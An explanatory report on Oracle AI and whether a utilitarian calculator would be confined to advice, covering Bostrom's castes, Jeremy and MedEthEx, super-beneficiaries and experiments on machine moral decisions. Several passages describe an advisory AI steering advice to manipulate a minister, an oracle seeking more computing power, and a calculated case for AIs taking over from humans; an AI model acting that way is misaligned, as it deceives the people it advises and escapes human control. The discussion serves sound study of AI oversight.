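# Oracle AI and whether humans would limit a utilitarian calculator to giving advice

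## What are an Oracle AI and a utilitarian calculator?

An Oracle AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence designed to affect the world only by answering questions. A utilitarian calculator is a machine that estimates how much total wellbeing each available option would produce and ranks the options accordingly. If someone built a utilitarian calculator whose rankings were good, people could let it carry out the top-ranked option, or they could have it recommend an option and let a human decide. In the second case, the calculator would be an Oracle AI.

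The two ideas have separate histories. Oracle AI comes from the literature on controlling machines far more capable than people. The forum LessWrong hosted much of the early debate, and its wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The utilitarian calculator goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who proposed in the late 18th century to decide what to do by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains. Programmers built a small working version in 2005.

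### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts very capable AI systems into four "castes". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a chapter guide for an online reading group, summarises three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. The fourth caste, the tool or Tool AI, is software that computes and displays results without pursuing goals of its own.

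A health minister with a fixed budget who wants to reduce malaria could use either a tool or an oracle. With a tool, the minister's staff enter case counts, rainfall and bed net prices, and the software ranks districts by deaths averted per dollar. Staff who doubt an assumption can change it and run the software again. With an oracle, the minister asks in ordinary language what would reduce malaria most for the money. The oracle answers that bed nets in the northern districts would, and gives its reasons. The nets are distributed only if the ministry orders it.

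A genie would carry out an instruction such as "reduce malaria in the north" by buying nets and hiring crews, and then stop. If it followed only the literal words, it could end malaria in a district by removing everyone who lived there, so Bostrom wanted any genie to follow the intention behind a command. A sovereign would need no instruction about malaria. Given a standing aim such as better health, it would decide for itself that malaria came first, run the campaign and move on to the next disease without having to ask anyone.

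Bostrom also considered a genie that describes the likely results of a command and waits for confirmation before it proceeds. Grace doubted how much such a preview would help. The genie cannot describe the whole future in a short conversation, so it has to choose what to mention, and it can flag only the features it already suspects the user would dislike. If it is unknowingly wrong about the user's values, the preview will leave out what matters. An oracle has the same limit, because a recommendation is also a short description of a large future.

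The castes overlap. A genie commanded only to answer questions is in effect an oracle. An oracle can stand in for a genie if the minister asks for step-by-step instructions and follows every one, so that the same nets reach the same villages. Bostrom concluded that the castes hardly differ in what they could ultimately bring about. People can take different precautions with each, though, and an oracle is the easiest to isolate from the world. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to do this in a 2012 paper.

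Grace suggested placing the castes on two scales. One is goal-directedness, which is how much a system acts on a set of preferences. The other is oversight, which is how much continuing say humans have in what it does. Oracles can fall at different points on the first scale. An oracle might be a tool with no aims, or it might be an agent that can pursue its aims only through its answers. Limiting a machine to advice settles how much oversight it gets, but not what, if anything, it is trying to achieve, which matters a great deal for a utilitarian calculator.

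### How to add up wellbeing

*Launching Utilitarianism.net*, which announced an online textbook on the subject, defines utilitarianism as the family of theories on which the rightness of actions depends only on the sum total of wellbeing they produce. The textbook's *Introduction to Utilitarianism* breaks the family's shared view into four parts:

- consequentialism: one ought always to promote overall value;
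- welfarism: the value of an outcome depends wholly on the wellbeing of the individuals in it;
- impartiality: a given amount of wellbeing counts the same whoever has it;
- aggregationism: the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains.

According to the textbook's chapter *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism*, classical utilitarianism also includes hedonism and the total view. Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The total view ranks populations of different sizes by their total wellbeing. A world of 100 people with 10 units of wellbeing each contains 1,000 units. A world of 300 people with 4 units each contains 1,200, so the total view ranks it higher, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the smaller world. In this report, total utilitarianism means the view that the right act is the one that yields the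 largest sum of wellbeing over all sentient beings, including animals and people not yet born.

Bentham identified the factors that go into a utilitarian calculation, and teaching notes from Lander University list six of them. Four apply to a pleasure or pain considered by itself: intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon the feeling will come). The other two, fecundity and purity, apply to the act that causes the feeling. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. Bentham then repeated the calculation for each person affected.

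The program of 2005 is called Jeremy, after Bentham. Its makers were Michael Anderson and Chris Armen, who are computer scientists, and the ethicist Susan Leigh Anderson. The general procedure behind it gives every option a score:

Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

Intensity ranges from +2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and duration might be measured in days. The option with the highest score is the right one. Here is a case with two options and two people, A and B.

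| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | +2 × 3 days × 0.8 = 4.8 | −1 × 2 days × 0.5 = −1.0 | 3.8 |
| Option 2 | +1 × 3 days × 1 = 3.0 | +1 × 2 days × 0.5 = 1.0 | 4.0 |

Option 2 wins by 0.2. If A were choosing for A alone, option 1 would win by 4.8 to 3.0, but impartiality requires including B's two days in the sum, which reverses the order. A slightly higher estimate would also have changed the result. If the user had put the chance of A's pleasure under option 1 at 0.84 instead of 0.8, option 1 would have scored 4.04 and come first.

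Jeremy is cruder than the formula. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an input screen where the user names each action and each person affected, then picks a rough amount of pleasure and a rough likelihood from short menus. The likelihoods stand for 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the user cannot enter a duration. If the case above were entered with A's certain pleasure as "very likely", Jeremy would score option 1 at 1.1 and option 2 at 1.3, and would again display option 2. When two actions tie for first place, Jeremy displays both, because they are equally correct under the theory, and the user has to choose on some other ground.

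Anderson and colleagues, who made Jeremy, thought that an ideal version might follow utilitarianism better than people do. It would do the arithmetic strictly where people guess, it would not favour friends, and it could go through every possible action. These advantages matter only if utilitarianism is worth following, and Anderson and colleagues thought it was not, at least as a complete theory. They wrote that most ethicists believe it conflicts with intuition, since it can permit violating one person's rights whenever the net result is good enough. Their example was killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

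So they moved on to MedEthEx, a program that weighs several duties against each other. When a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, it advises the health worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma has 18 possible cases. The program trained on four of them, with answers drawn from ethicists, and arrived at a rule that covered the other 14.

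MedEthEx, like Jeremy, only advises. Anderson and colleagues gave four practical reasons for starting with advice. A designer can limit an advisor to a few users and a few kinds of case. The public would probably accept a machine that advises more easily than one that tries to behave ethically on its own. An advisor can ask its users for information it lacks. And ethicists do not agree on every dilemma, so an advisor can leave the hard ones to its users. The group saw autonomous moral machines as the next, more contentious step. Philosophers later called the advisory kind an "artificial moral advisor". In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed it as a way to improve human moral decisions.

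### The reporting machine and the maximising machine

The machine ethics symposium where Jeremy's makers presented their work, held by the American AI research society AAAI, also included a proposal for a utilitarian machine that acts (AAAI, 2005). *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes a household robot that would choose whatever action had the highest expected value for human health and safety. The first version would look after one person in a laboratory fitted out as a home. It would read the person's heart rhythm and blood pressure from a wearable sensor, and if it recognised a heart attack or stroke, it would call the emergency services and give aspirin and oxygen. It would also mop the floor when the user was least likely to walk across it, which it might work out by asking whether the user would be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

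Jeremy and the Utilibot both ask a human user questions, but Jeremy's user then decides what to do, whereas the Utilibot makes the decision itself. The Utilibot was only a design, and it dealt with one person's physical wellbeing, which is much narrower than the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. Still, the two systems show that "utilitarian calculator" can mean two quite different machines. A reporting machine works out which option would produce the most wellbeing and displays the result, while a maximising machine has its own goal of increasing total wellbeing and chooses every action by that standard.

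Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made much the same distinction for AI in general in a 2012 essay that Grace (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence 16*. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can pick another, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking the first. A tool that scored actions by total wellbeing would likewise only report its results.

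A maximising machine that can only display text on a screen still maximises rather than simply reporting. Its sentences are its only actions, and it will choose them by their consequences, as it would any other action. Suppose that bed nets in the north would yield 90 units of wellbeing and a hospital in the capital 60. For political reasons, the minister will never fund the nets and will do nothing if told that they are best, but would build the hospital on the machine's advice. A reporting machine would display 90 and 60. A maximising machine would recommend the hospital, because that reply leads to 60 units and recommending nets leads to 0.

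Grace's guide illustrates this with paperclips. Software could search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if someone carried it out, or for a string of words that would produce many paperclips if someone read it. The search over plans doesn't reward persuasion, because an excellent plan scores well even if it sounds too awful to follow, while the search over words mostly rewards persuasion.

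People disagree about whether a very capable reporting machine is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, objected that answering questions already involves a kind of goal-seeking, even though it appears to need no goals. He reasoned that good answers are rare among all possible answers, so a system that finds them has to direct its own search, decide what to learn and discard what does not help. LessWrong's entry adds that an oracle seeking correct beliefs might conclude that more computing power would improve them, and try to get it. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought it was a category error to describe a tool as wanting anything.

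The objection shows that we cannot assume a reporting machine has no aims. It does not show that the aim would be total wellbeing, and a machine that aims to "answer this question correctly" has no motive to name the hospital when nets are better. Karnofsky's argument was based on the software of 2012, in which programmers could separate the calculating step from what came after. It carries less weight for systems that are trained rather than explicitly programmed. One reader of *Superintelligence 16* had given up the idea of a goalless AI on this ground after reading the AI researcher Paul Christiano, reasoning that people might try and fail to write a program that pursues no goal.

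### Forecasts and weights

An answer to a moral question has a factual part and an evaluative part. The factual part is a prediction of what will happen, such as how many children will catch malaria with and without the nets, for how long, and with what probability. The evaluative part is a judgment about how to weigh those outcomes, including whose wellbeing counts, how much worse a severe illness is than a mild one, and whether a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. People can agree on either part and disagree on the other. For example, two officials who accept the same malaria forecast may still disagree about the nets because one gives extra weight to the worst-off district and the other adds up the benefits without extra weight for anyone.

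Jeremy relies on its user for forecasts and supplies the value judgements itself, which is almost the reverse of what one might expect from a computer. The program has no information about the world. Besides doing the arithmetic, it counts everyone equally, puts pleasures and pains on one scale, and chooses the option with the largest total. Its menu also has values built in, since a "very pleasurable" experience counts for exactly twice as much as a "somewhat pleasurable" one.

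LessWrong's entry distinguishes predictors from advisors in a taxonomy that Luke Muehlhauser based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. A predictor takes a body of data and returns probabilities for future data, so it deals only in facts. An advisor gathers data and answers an informal question about what people ought to do. According to the entry, an advisor is no easier to build than an AI that is safe because it fully shares human values, which makes sense if good advice depends on a full account of what people value. A utilitarian calculator avoids this difficulty by combining a predictor with a fixed rule, which is to judge outcomes by the sum of wellbeing. It needs no further account of human values, but if the rule is wrong, more accurate predictions will not correct the advice.

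The factual part also has limits. Critics of utilitarian machines have objected that nobody can compute every consequence of every action, for everyone, for all time. Cloos replied that this confuses a criterion for what makes an act right with a procedure for deciding what to do. Most utilitarians use the theory as a criterion and leave the choice of procedure open, so a machine can work with probabilities and pick the action with the highest expected value. The reply is sound, but on the version of the theory the critics had in mind, an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences, while the machine ranks acts by its own estimates. A calculator can therefore apply the utilitarian rule correctly and still recommend the wrong act by utilitarian standards, as Jeremy would if its user misjudged a likelihood.

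The distinction also affects what "only advice" means. A ministry might ask the machine only for forecasts and do all the weighing itself, ask for a ranking and see the forecasts and weights behind it, or ask for a single recommendation and see nothing else. A human makes the final decision in all three cases, but has progressively less to judge.

### Would people confine it, would that work, and should they?

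Whether people would limit a utilitarian calculator to giving advice depends on human behavior, so the relevant evidence is psychological and political. This evidence covers what people say they want from such a machine, how they treat machine advice, and what governments and companies do when a machine that acts would save them time or money. Anderson and colleagues predicted that the public would more easily accept an advisor.

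Whether the confinement would work depends partly on how engineers design the channels, incentives and checks on the answers, and partly on what readers do with those answers. A system that can only produce text can still achieve its goals if its readers do whatever the text recommends.

Whether people should confine the machine to giving advice is a moral question, and the answer need not follow from a person's view of utilitarianism. A committed utilitarian might want humans to make the final decision because the forecasts could be wrong or the machine badly built. Someone who rejects utilitarianism might let the machine act alone in a narrow field, such as allocating bed nets, where almost everyone agrees on what a good result is. If the calculator really is better than the ministry at preventing malaria, more people fall ill each week that its recommendation waits for a signature. Anyone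 who favours confinement has to weigh that harm against the risks of letting the machine act.

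## Why might people refuse to let a utilitarian calculator act?

Few people would mind if a calculator that recommended bed nets for the northern districts also ordered them. People would have more reason to object if it recommended something terrible, or if its rule or its figures were wrong. They might also object to a machine making the decision at all, even if it decided well.

### It could recommend something appalling

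In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an imaginary creature called a utility monster, which gains far more from anything people give up than those people lose. If a meal is worth 10 units of wellbeing to a person and 500 to the monster, total utilitarianism favours giving the monster the meal. The same reasoning applies to the next meal, and so on until everyone else has starved. Nozick found it unacceptable that the theory seemed to require this.

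Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that engineers might one day build something like the utility monster. They called it a super-beneficiary, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and listed nine ways conscious software could become one. Software can copy itself quickly. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year. It might also need much less to live on. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life.

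Digital pleasures might be more intense as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of future offspring, while no single meal matters that much. A designer of minds would not have this constraint. All of this assumes that software can be conscious, which nobody has established.

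Shulman and Bostrom write that once there were super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more wellbeing from resources than humans do, a simple utilitarian view would require humans to transfer everything to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They propose a compromise that lets humans keep 0.01% of all resources. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and each yields 1,000 units of wellbeing if it goes to super-beneficiaries and 1 if it goes to humans. Giving super-beneficiaries everything would produce 10,000,000 units of wellbeing, and the compromise would produce 9,999,001. A utilitarian calculator that could act on its conclusions would therefore reject the compromise and leave humans with nothing.

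| Policy | Super-beneficiaries' wellbeing | Humans' wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| C: 0.01% to humans, the rest to super-beneficiaries | 9,999,000 | 1 | 9,999,001 |

Policy C gives up 999 units out of ten million, or about 0.01% of the total. Shulman and Bostrom think that C could be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view. The table doesn't show this, since humans get 1 unit under C and 10,000 under A. Their claim depends on digital minds making the world so rich that 0.01% of its wealth is a fortune, and on people gaining little from wealth beyond that. If both are true, nobody loses much under the compromise.

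But a strict calculator would still rank B above C, because ten million is more than 9,999,001. Shulman and Bostrom favour C to hedge against moral error, respect different moral views and avoid conflict, and the calculator's sum includes none of these aims. People who agreed with them would therefore want to see the machine's ranking and then choose C, its second option. They could do this only if the machine gave advice instead of acting.

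*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published in September 2026 in AI Frontiers, an online magazine about AI, criticizes the compromise. It argues that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humans with AIs, and it likens the human share under policy C to a terrarium. Its main objection is that nobody controls the future precisely enough to guarantee such a split. People may have to choose between a course that secures human survival and one that promises far more wellbeing at some risk of extinction. In that case, they could not protect humanity by giving up only a little wellbeing. The commentary describes a scenario in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge of society. Utilitarians who thought that AIs would make better decisions might then be tempted to release AIs capable of taking over.

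Suppose the vote leaves half of all resources with humans and half with super-beneficiaries. By the figures above, the total is 5,005,000. A takeover has a 70% chance of leading to policy C and a 30% chance of leading to policy B, in which humans die out. Its expected total is about 9,999,301, so the calculator scores it nearly twice as high as the vote. The risk of extinction adds 300 units to the takeover's score, because whatever humans lose goes to beings that benefit a thousand times as much from it.

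*Suicidal Compassion* also claims that utilitarians have great influence at AI companies. It cites career and family ties between company staff and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. It also cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. This evidence is thin, and AI Frontiers grants that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction. Its argument about utilitarianism doesn't depend on how many people hold the theory.

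The commentary proposes replacing utilitarianism with "Eigenism", the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. That would normally favour humans over distant machines. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered a principle of this kind and noticed that it might not always favour humans, because people may come to have closer ties to the digital minds that work for them, for instance as advisors, than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

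Utilitarians can also question the intuition behind Nozick's example. One standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that nobody can really imagine a single life good enough to outweigh everyone else's. Chappell suggests in *Negative Utility Monsters* that people instead picture a creature that is already doing well and becomes somewhat happier. Starving everyone to make that creature happier would lower total wellbeing, so utilitarianism condemns it too. Chappell then imagines a monster that starts out in agony. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this creature a year of torture. If nobody owned these resources, Chappell thinks it would be right to give the creature all of them, even though its interests would then outweigh everyone else's combined.

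A critic might answer that Chappell's reply covers only a single being that outweighs humans, not a large number of digital minds that do so together. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two cases. A limit on how good one life can be doesn't limit the number of lives, so a calculator could still arrive at policy B by counting a trillion contented programs, even if none of them is a utility monster.

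The online textbook's chapter *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses* gives a more general reply. On this view, sophisticated utilitarians know that their reasoning is limited, so they follow commonsense norms except in exceptional circumstances. A human utilitarian who came across a clever argument for extinction would have good reason to distrust it. The reply offers less protection against a calculator, whose purpose is to overcome those limits. The better it became at predicting consequences, the less reason it would have to defer to common sense, and people would have to trust it to recognise an exceptional case.

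A machine could reach an appalling conclusion even without super-beneficiaries. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a benevolent superintelligence that knows more about human values than humans do. It studies conscious life on Earth and finds that almost no creature's life contains more good than bad. People fail to notice this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to stay alive. The machine also discovers that people unknowingly consider preventing suffering more important than creating joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it decides to act accordingly.

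Metzinger was not predicting this, and he allowed that the machine's finding about suffering might be false. The machine is also not a total utilitarian, because it minimises suffering instead of maximising happiness. But a total utilitarian calculator that accepted the same finding could still reach the same conclusion. If all future lives on Earth would add up to −50 units of wellbeing, an empty planet would rank higher, at 0.

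Metzinger expected humans to declare war on such a machine. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor asks how the machine could have reached its conclusion. Gloor argues that there is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so the result depends largely on its makers' judgement calls. A machine made to infer values from people's actual choices could never find that people are biased towards existing, but one made to work out what better-informed people would want might. The makers could also rule out in advance any answer that treats the wish to go on living as a mistake. This would protect people from Metzinger's machine, but it would also stop the machine from correcting them if they were mistaken.

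The utility monster is mainly a problem for machines that add up wellbeing, though Shulman and Bostrom show that other principles face a milder version of it. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds, and those minds grew numerous enough, each payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. Metzinger's example applies more broadly, because any machine that draws new conclusions from human values could reach one that most humans reject.

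### The theory could be wrong

Someone who knew exactly what policy B would do might still be unsure whether it was right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. One way to handle it is to score each option under each theory, weight each score by one's confidence in that theory, and add up the results. Here are the three policies' scores for someone equally confident in total utilitarianism and in a view on which only human interests count. The best policy under each theory gets 100, and C gets 90 on the human-centred view, following Shulman and Bostrom's estimate.

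| Policy | Total utilitarianism | Human-centred view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0.1 | 100 | 50.05 |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C: 0.01% to humans | 99.99 | 90 | about 95 |

C wins easily, so utilitarians can best answer the worry that their theory is wrong by building that doubt into the machine. But somebody has to decide how much confidence each theory deserves, and that can't be worked out from utilitarianism itself. Somebody also has to choose the scale. If the machine used raw totals instead of scores out of 100, a person only 10% confident in utilitarianism would value B at 1,000,000 and A at 10,000, just because the utilitarian numbers are so large. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some methods of handling moral uncertainty would require people to spend everything on super-beneficiaries while believing that this was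 probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that moral uncertainty favours setting something aside for humans.

The method also gives little guidance in the case raised as a concern in AI Frontiers, where C is unavailable. A and B then score almost equally, and someone whose confidence in utilitarianism rose from 50% to 51% would switch from A to B. Extinction cannot be undone if the theory later turns out to be false, so a person who expects to learn more about ethics has another reason to choose A.

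An error in a machine's moral theory does more damage when the machine is powerful. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. The genie will enforce whatever moral theory people give it, throughout the universe and forever. Muehlhauser and Helm give it two properties that they also expect of a very powerful AI. "Superpower" means that it achieves its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected, and "literalness" means that it follows the exact wording of a goal without common sense.

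Muehlhauser and Helm then consider what such a machine might do under different versions of utilitarianism. If told to maximise human pleasure, which neuroscientists have traced to particular regions of the brain, it might alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground felt as good as anything could. If pleasure meant any reward signal in any mind, it might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at the maximum. If told to minimise human suffering, it might kill everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy human desires, it would find that each person's desires conflict with one another and with other people's, and it might rewire everyone to want something easy to provide.

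The more options such a machine has, the more harm the same flaw in its definition of wellbeing can do. Suppose the ministry's calculator measures wellbeing by activity in the brain's reward system. As long as it only chooses between bed nets and a hospital, the flaw does little harm, because healthy children score higher than sick ones and the measure rises with real wellbeing. If the machine can also alter brains, the option with the highest score is likely to be one that raises the measure without a matching rise in wellbeing.

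A utilitarian can fairly answer that other theories would do no better, and Muehlhauser and Helm largely agree. They argue that a powerful machine would treat rules outside its goals as obstacles and find ways round them. A rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", would need a definition of harm, which brings back the original difficulty. They also distrust machines that learn ethics from examples. They retell a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. MedEthEx only had to handle cases like those it learned from, but a far more powerful machine would create situations unlike any in its training.

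Muehlhauser and Helm do not claim to have shown that every moral theory would fail. They see promise in having a machine aim at what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had, though they leave open whose values it should start from and whether those values would converge. Their worry that a machine would take instructions too literally was also more apt in 2012 than it is now, because language models trained on human writing usually grasp what people mean by an ordinary request. But a machine can understand what people mean by wellbeing and still pursue something else.

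### The inputs could be wrong

A calculator with the right theory still needs to put everyone's wellbeing on one scale. The standard way of expressing preferences as numbers, devised by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, doesn't provide one. It measures how strongly a person wants one thing compared with other things that person wants, so doubling all of a person's numbers doesn't change the choices they describe. Suppose a clinic is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, while a school is worth 0 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. The clinic has the higher total, 1 to 0.6. If someone doubles Ben's numbers, the school has the higher total, 1.2 to 1, even though Ben's preferences are the same.

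One solution is to give every individual's preferences equal influence. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person. A calculator that adds up pleasures and pains avoids this problem, but it needs a common measure of how intense feelings are, which was simply assumed in Jeremy's menu.

Comparisons between species are harder. In September 2026 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argued that insects, taken together, matter more than people. The economist Noah Smith reported that the post attracted a huge amount of scorn. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, Smith (2026) called the comparison useful because it exposes flaws in utilitarianism that AI will make harder to ignore.

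What a utilitarian calculator would do depends on how much an insect's wellbeing counts relative to a human's, which nobody knows how to measure. If there are a billion insects for every human and each counts for a millionth of a human, insects matter a thousand times as much as people in total, and the calculator should spend the health budget on them. If each counts for a trillionth, they matter a thousandth as much, and the calculator can almost ignore them. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same question about minds of different sizes. The largest total wellbeing comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if a mind's wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the best use of resources.

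Smith adds that utilitarians have trouble putting a value on death. It might count as zero, since nothing matters to the dead, or as far below zero, since people will do almost anything to avoid dying. The choice affects how large a risk of extinction a calculator would accept for a chance of utopia.

Forecasts of distant effects have a similar weakness. Suppose one programme will certainly produce 1,000 units of wellbeing, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of producing ten billion. The second has an expected value of 10,000 and ranks first. If its true chance is one in a hundred million, its expected value is only 100 and it ranks second. Nobody has a record of comparable cases that could show which probability is right.

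Utilitarians reply that imperfect figures are better than none. A minister who funds a hospital instead of bed nets has already compared the wellbeing of different people without writing the comparison down, and a calculator would at least show its estimates. This is a good reply, but it supports using the calculator more than letting it act. *The Abusability Objection*, another chapter of the textbook, reports the worry that even well-meaning people could cause a disaster by blindly following a miscalculation. That gives utilitarians, too, a reason to want a human check.

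Any machine that considers consequences can make a bad forecast. The difficulty of comparing different beings' welfare affects utilitarian machines most, because everything they do depends on one total that covers all sentient beings. A machine built to keep promises, or to respect a patient's refusal of treatment, would not need to know how many insects are worth one human.

### Who should decide?

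People might want to make the decision themselves even if the theory was right and every figure accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas gives several reasons why they should. He criticises the view, which he finds common among AI scientists, that ethics consists of predicting outcomes and choosing the one that best satisfies people's preferences. Total utilitarianism can replace preferences with wellbeing, but it also treats ethics as optimisation.

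Tasioulas holds that there are many values, including friendship, achievement, justice and mercy, and that they cannot always be measured on one scale. Someone choosing a career may find that teaching suits them better than surgery but still have several options, none better than the others. If a machine ranked one of these first, the ranking would have no basis. People also develop their characters by choosing among such options, and they lose that chance if a machine chooses for them.

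Tasioulas's argument for human authority applies even when there is only one acceptable answer. He compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Patients want an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine produces it. A defendant has reason to care who passes sentence, even if a robot judge would be less biased and more consistent than a human one. Citizens who live under the rule of law answer to one another, and a machine has no part in that relationship. A human judge can give reasons that the defendant can follow and can be held responsible for the decision. Similarly, if a minister sends bed nets north and children die in the south, their parents can demand an explanation and vote against the government, but they have no comparable power over a machine.

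Taking part also matters in itself, according to Tasioulas. A government could make everyone happy by putting a drug in the water supply, but he thinks people live well by engaging successfully in worthwhile activities, not by passively feeling pleasure. Voting and public debate help citizens reach better decisions, and also express their equal standing. AI Frontiers makes a narrower democratic objection, that a worldview most of the public rejects should not steer such a powerful technology. Not everyone is attached to self-government, however, and Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI.

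A utilitarian would reply that good institutions are those that produce good results. *Arguments for Utilitarianism* observes that when people assess property and tax law, they look for arrangements that tend to secure good results overall. A utilitarian can defend elections and human judges on this basis, since officials who must answer for their mistakes may make fewer of them. A calculator could also count participation as part of wellbeing, and would then give a lower score to taking a decision away from people.

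This defence would fail if a machine's decisions became good enough to make up for the lost participation. A utilitarian would then have to let the machine decide, whereas Tasioulas would still object to the robot judge. They disagree about whether better results alone can outweigh a person's claim to a human decision.

Tasioulas's point about values that share no scale applies only to machines that rank every option on a single scale, but his point about the judge applies to a machine with any moral theory, including his own. The point about the judge applies more strongly to some tasks than to others. Estimating how many deaths bed nets would prevent in each district resembles a diagnosis, and people may be content to leave it to a machine. Deciding that the southern districts must wait for nets is closer to passing sentence, because the people who lose out can reasonably expect an explanation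 from someone who answers to them.

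## Do experiments show that people want moral machines only to advise?

Experiments show fairly clearly that people would rather have a human than a machine make a life-and-death decision. There is weaker evidence that they would welcome a machine that only advises. In one small study that offered this option, most participants chose a doctor advised by a machine. But in other studies, people trusted moral advice less when it came from a machine, and many let a machine decide when they read that it succeeded far more often than a doctor.

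### Who people think should decide

Much of the early evidence comes from the psychologists Bigman and Gray. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), they recruited Americans and Canadians online and gave each a short description of a decision. Usually one group read that a person would make it and another that a machine would. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that someone should forbid it from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a score for how permissible participants found it for that person or machine to decide.

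| Decision | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Risky operation, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Risky operation, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |

A score of 3 is neutral, so people were only mildly opposed to a self-driving car making these choices but firmly opposed to the parole computer, which Bigman and Gray called CompNet. The wording may have widened the parole gap, because participants read that parole depends partly on a convict's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims, which a computer seems poorly suited to judge. Participants in the drone study read that the machine had no emotional compassion at all. When Bigman and Gray repeated that study without the remark, the gap was still 1.12.

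People preferred a human even when the decision turned out well. In one version of a separate drone study, the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Participants approved more of both decision-makers in that version, but the gap between them did not change significantly. This fits Tasioulas's view that it matters who decides, not only how good the decision is. It isn't strong support for it, because one good result is weak evidence that a machine is reliable. A participant could be glad that the child recovered and still think the machine had been lucky.

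Bigman and Gray's explanation is that machines seem to lack a full mind. Participants rated CompNet's ability to think at 2.73 out of 5 and its ability to feel at 1.20, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the parole committee. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in permissibility. But when Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and a script about its emotions, its score for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, while permissibility barely changed (2.29 to 2.43). They suspect that some people found a machine with feelings unnerving, which cancelled out any gain. It is also possible that people rate a machine's mind lower because they dislike the idea of it deciding.

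### Advice, override and track records

Bigman and Gray used their surgery case to test whether people would accept a machine as an advisor. A child hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Of the 100 participants asked who should make the decision, 96 chose a human. Sixty-four of them wanted Dr Jones to decide with a recommendation from a computer called HealthComp, and 32 wanted Dr Jones to decide alone. The other four participants wanted HealthComp to decide.

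This is the most direct evidence that people prefer machines to have an advisory role, but there is little of it. Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive and ask readers to treat it with caution. It used one scenario and gave no information about how good either party was at such decisions. The advised doctor may also have looked like an option with no drawbacks, since it offered two opinions instead of one. In practice, waiting for a human decision takes time, and a doctor may overrule good advice.

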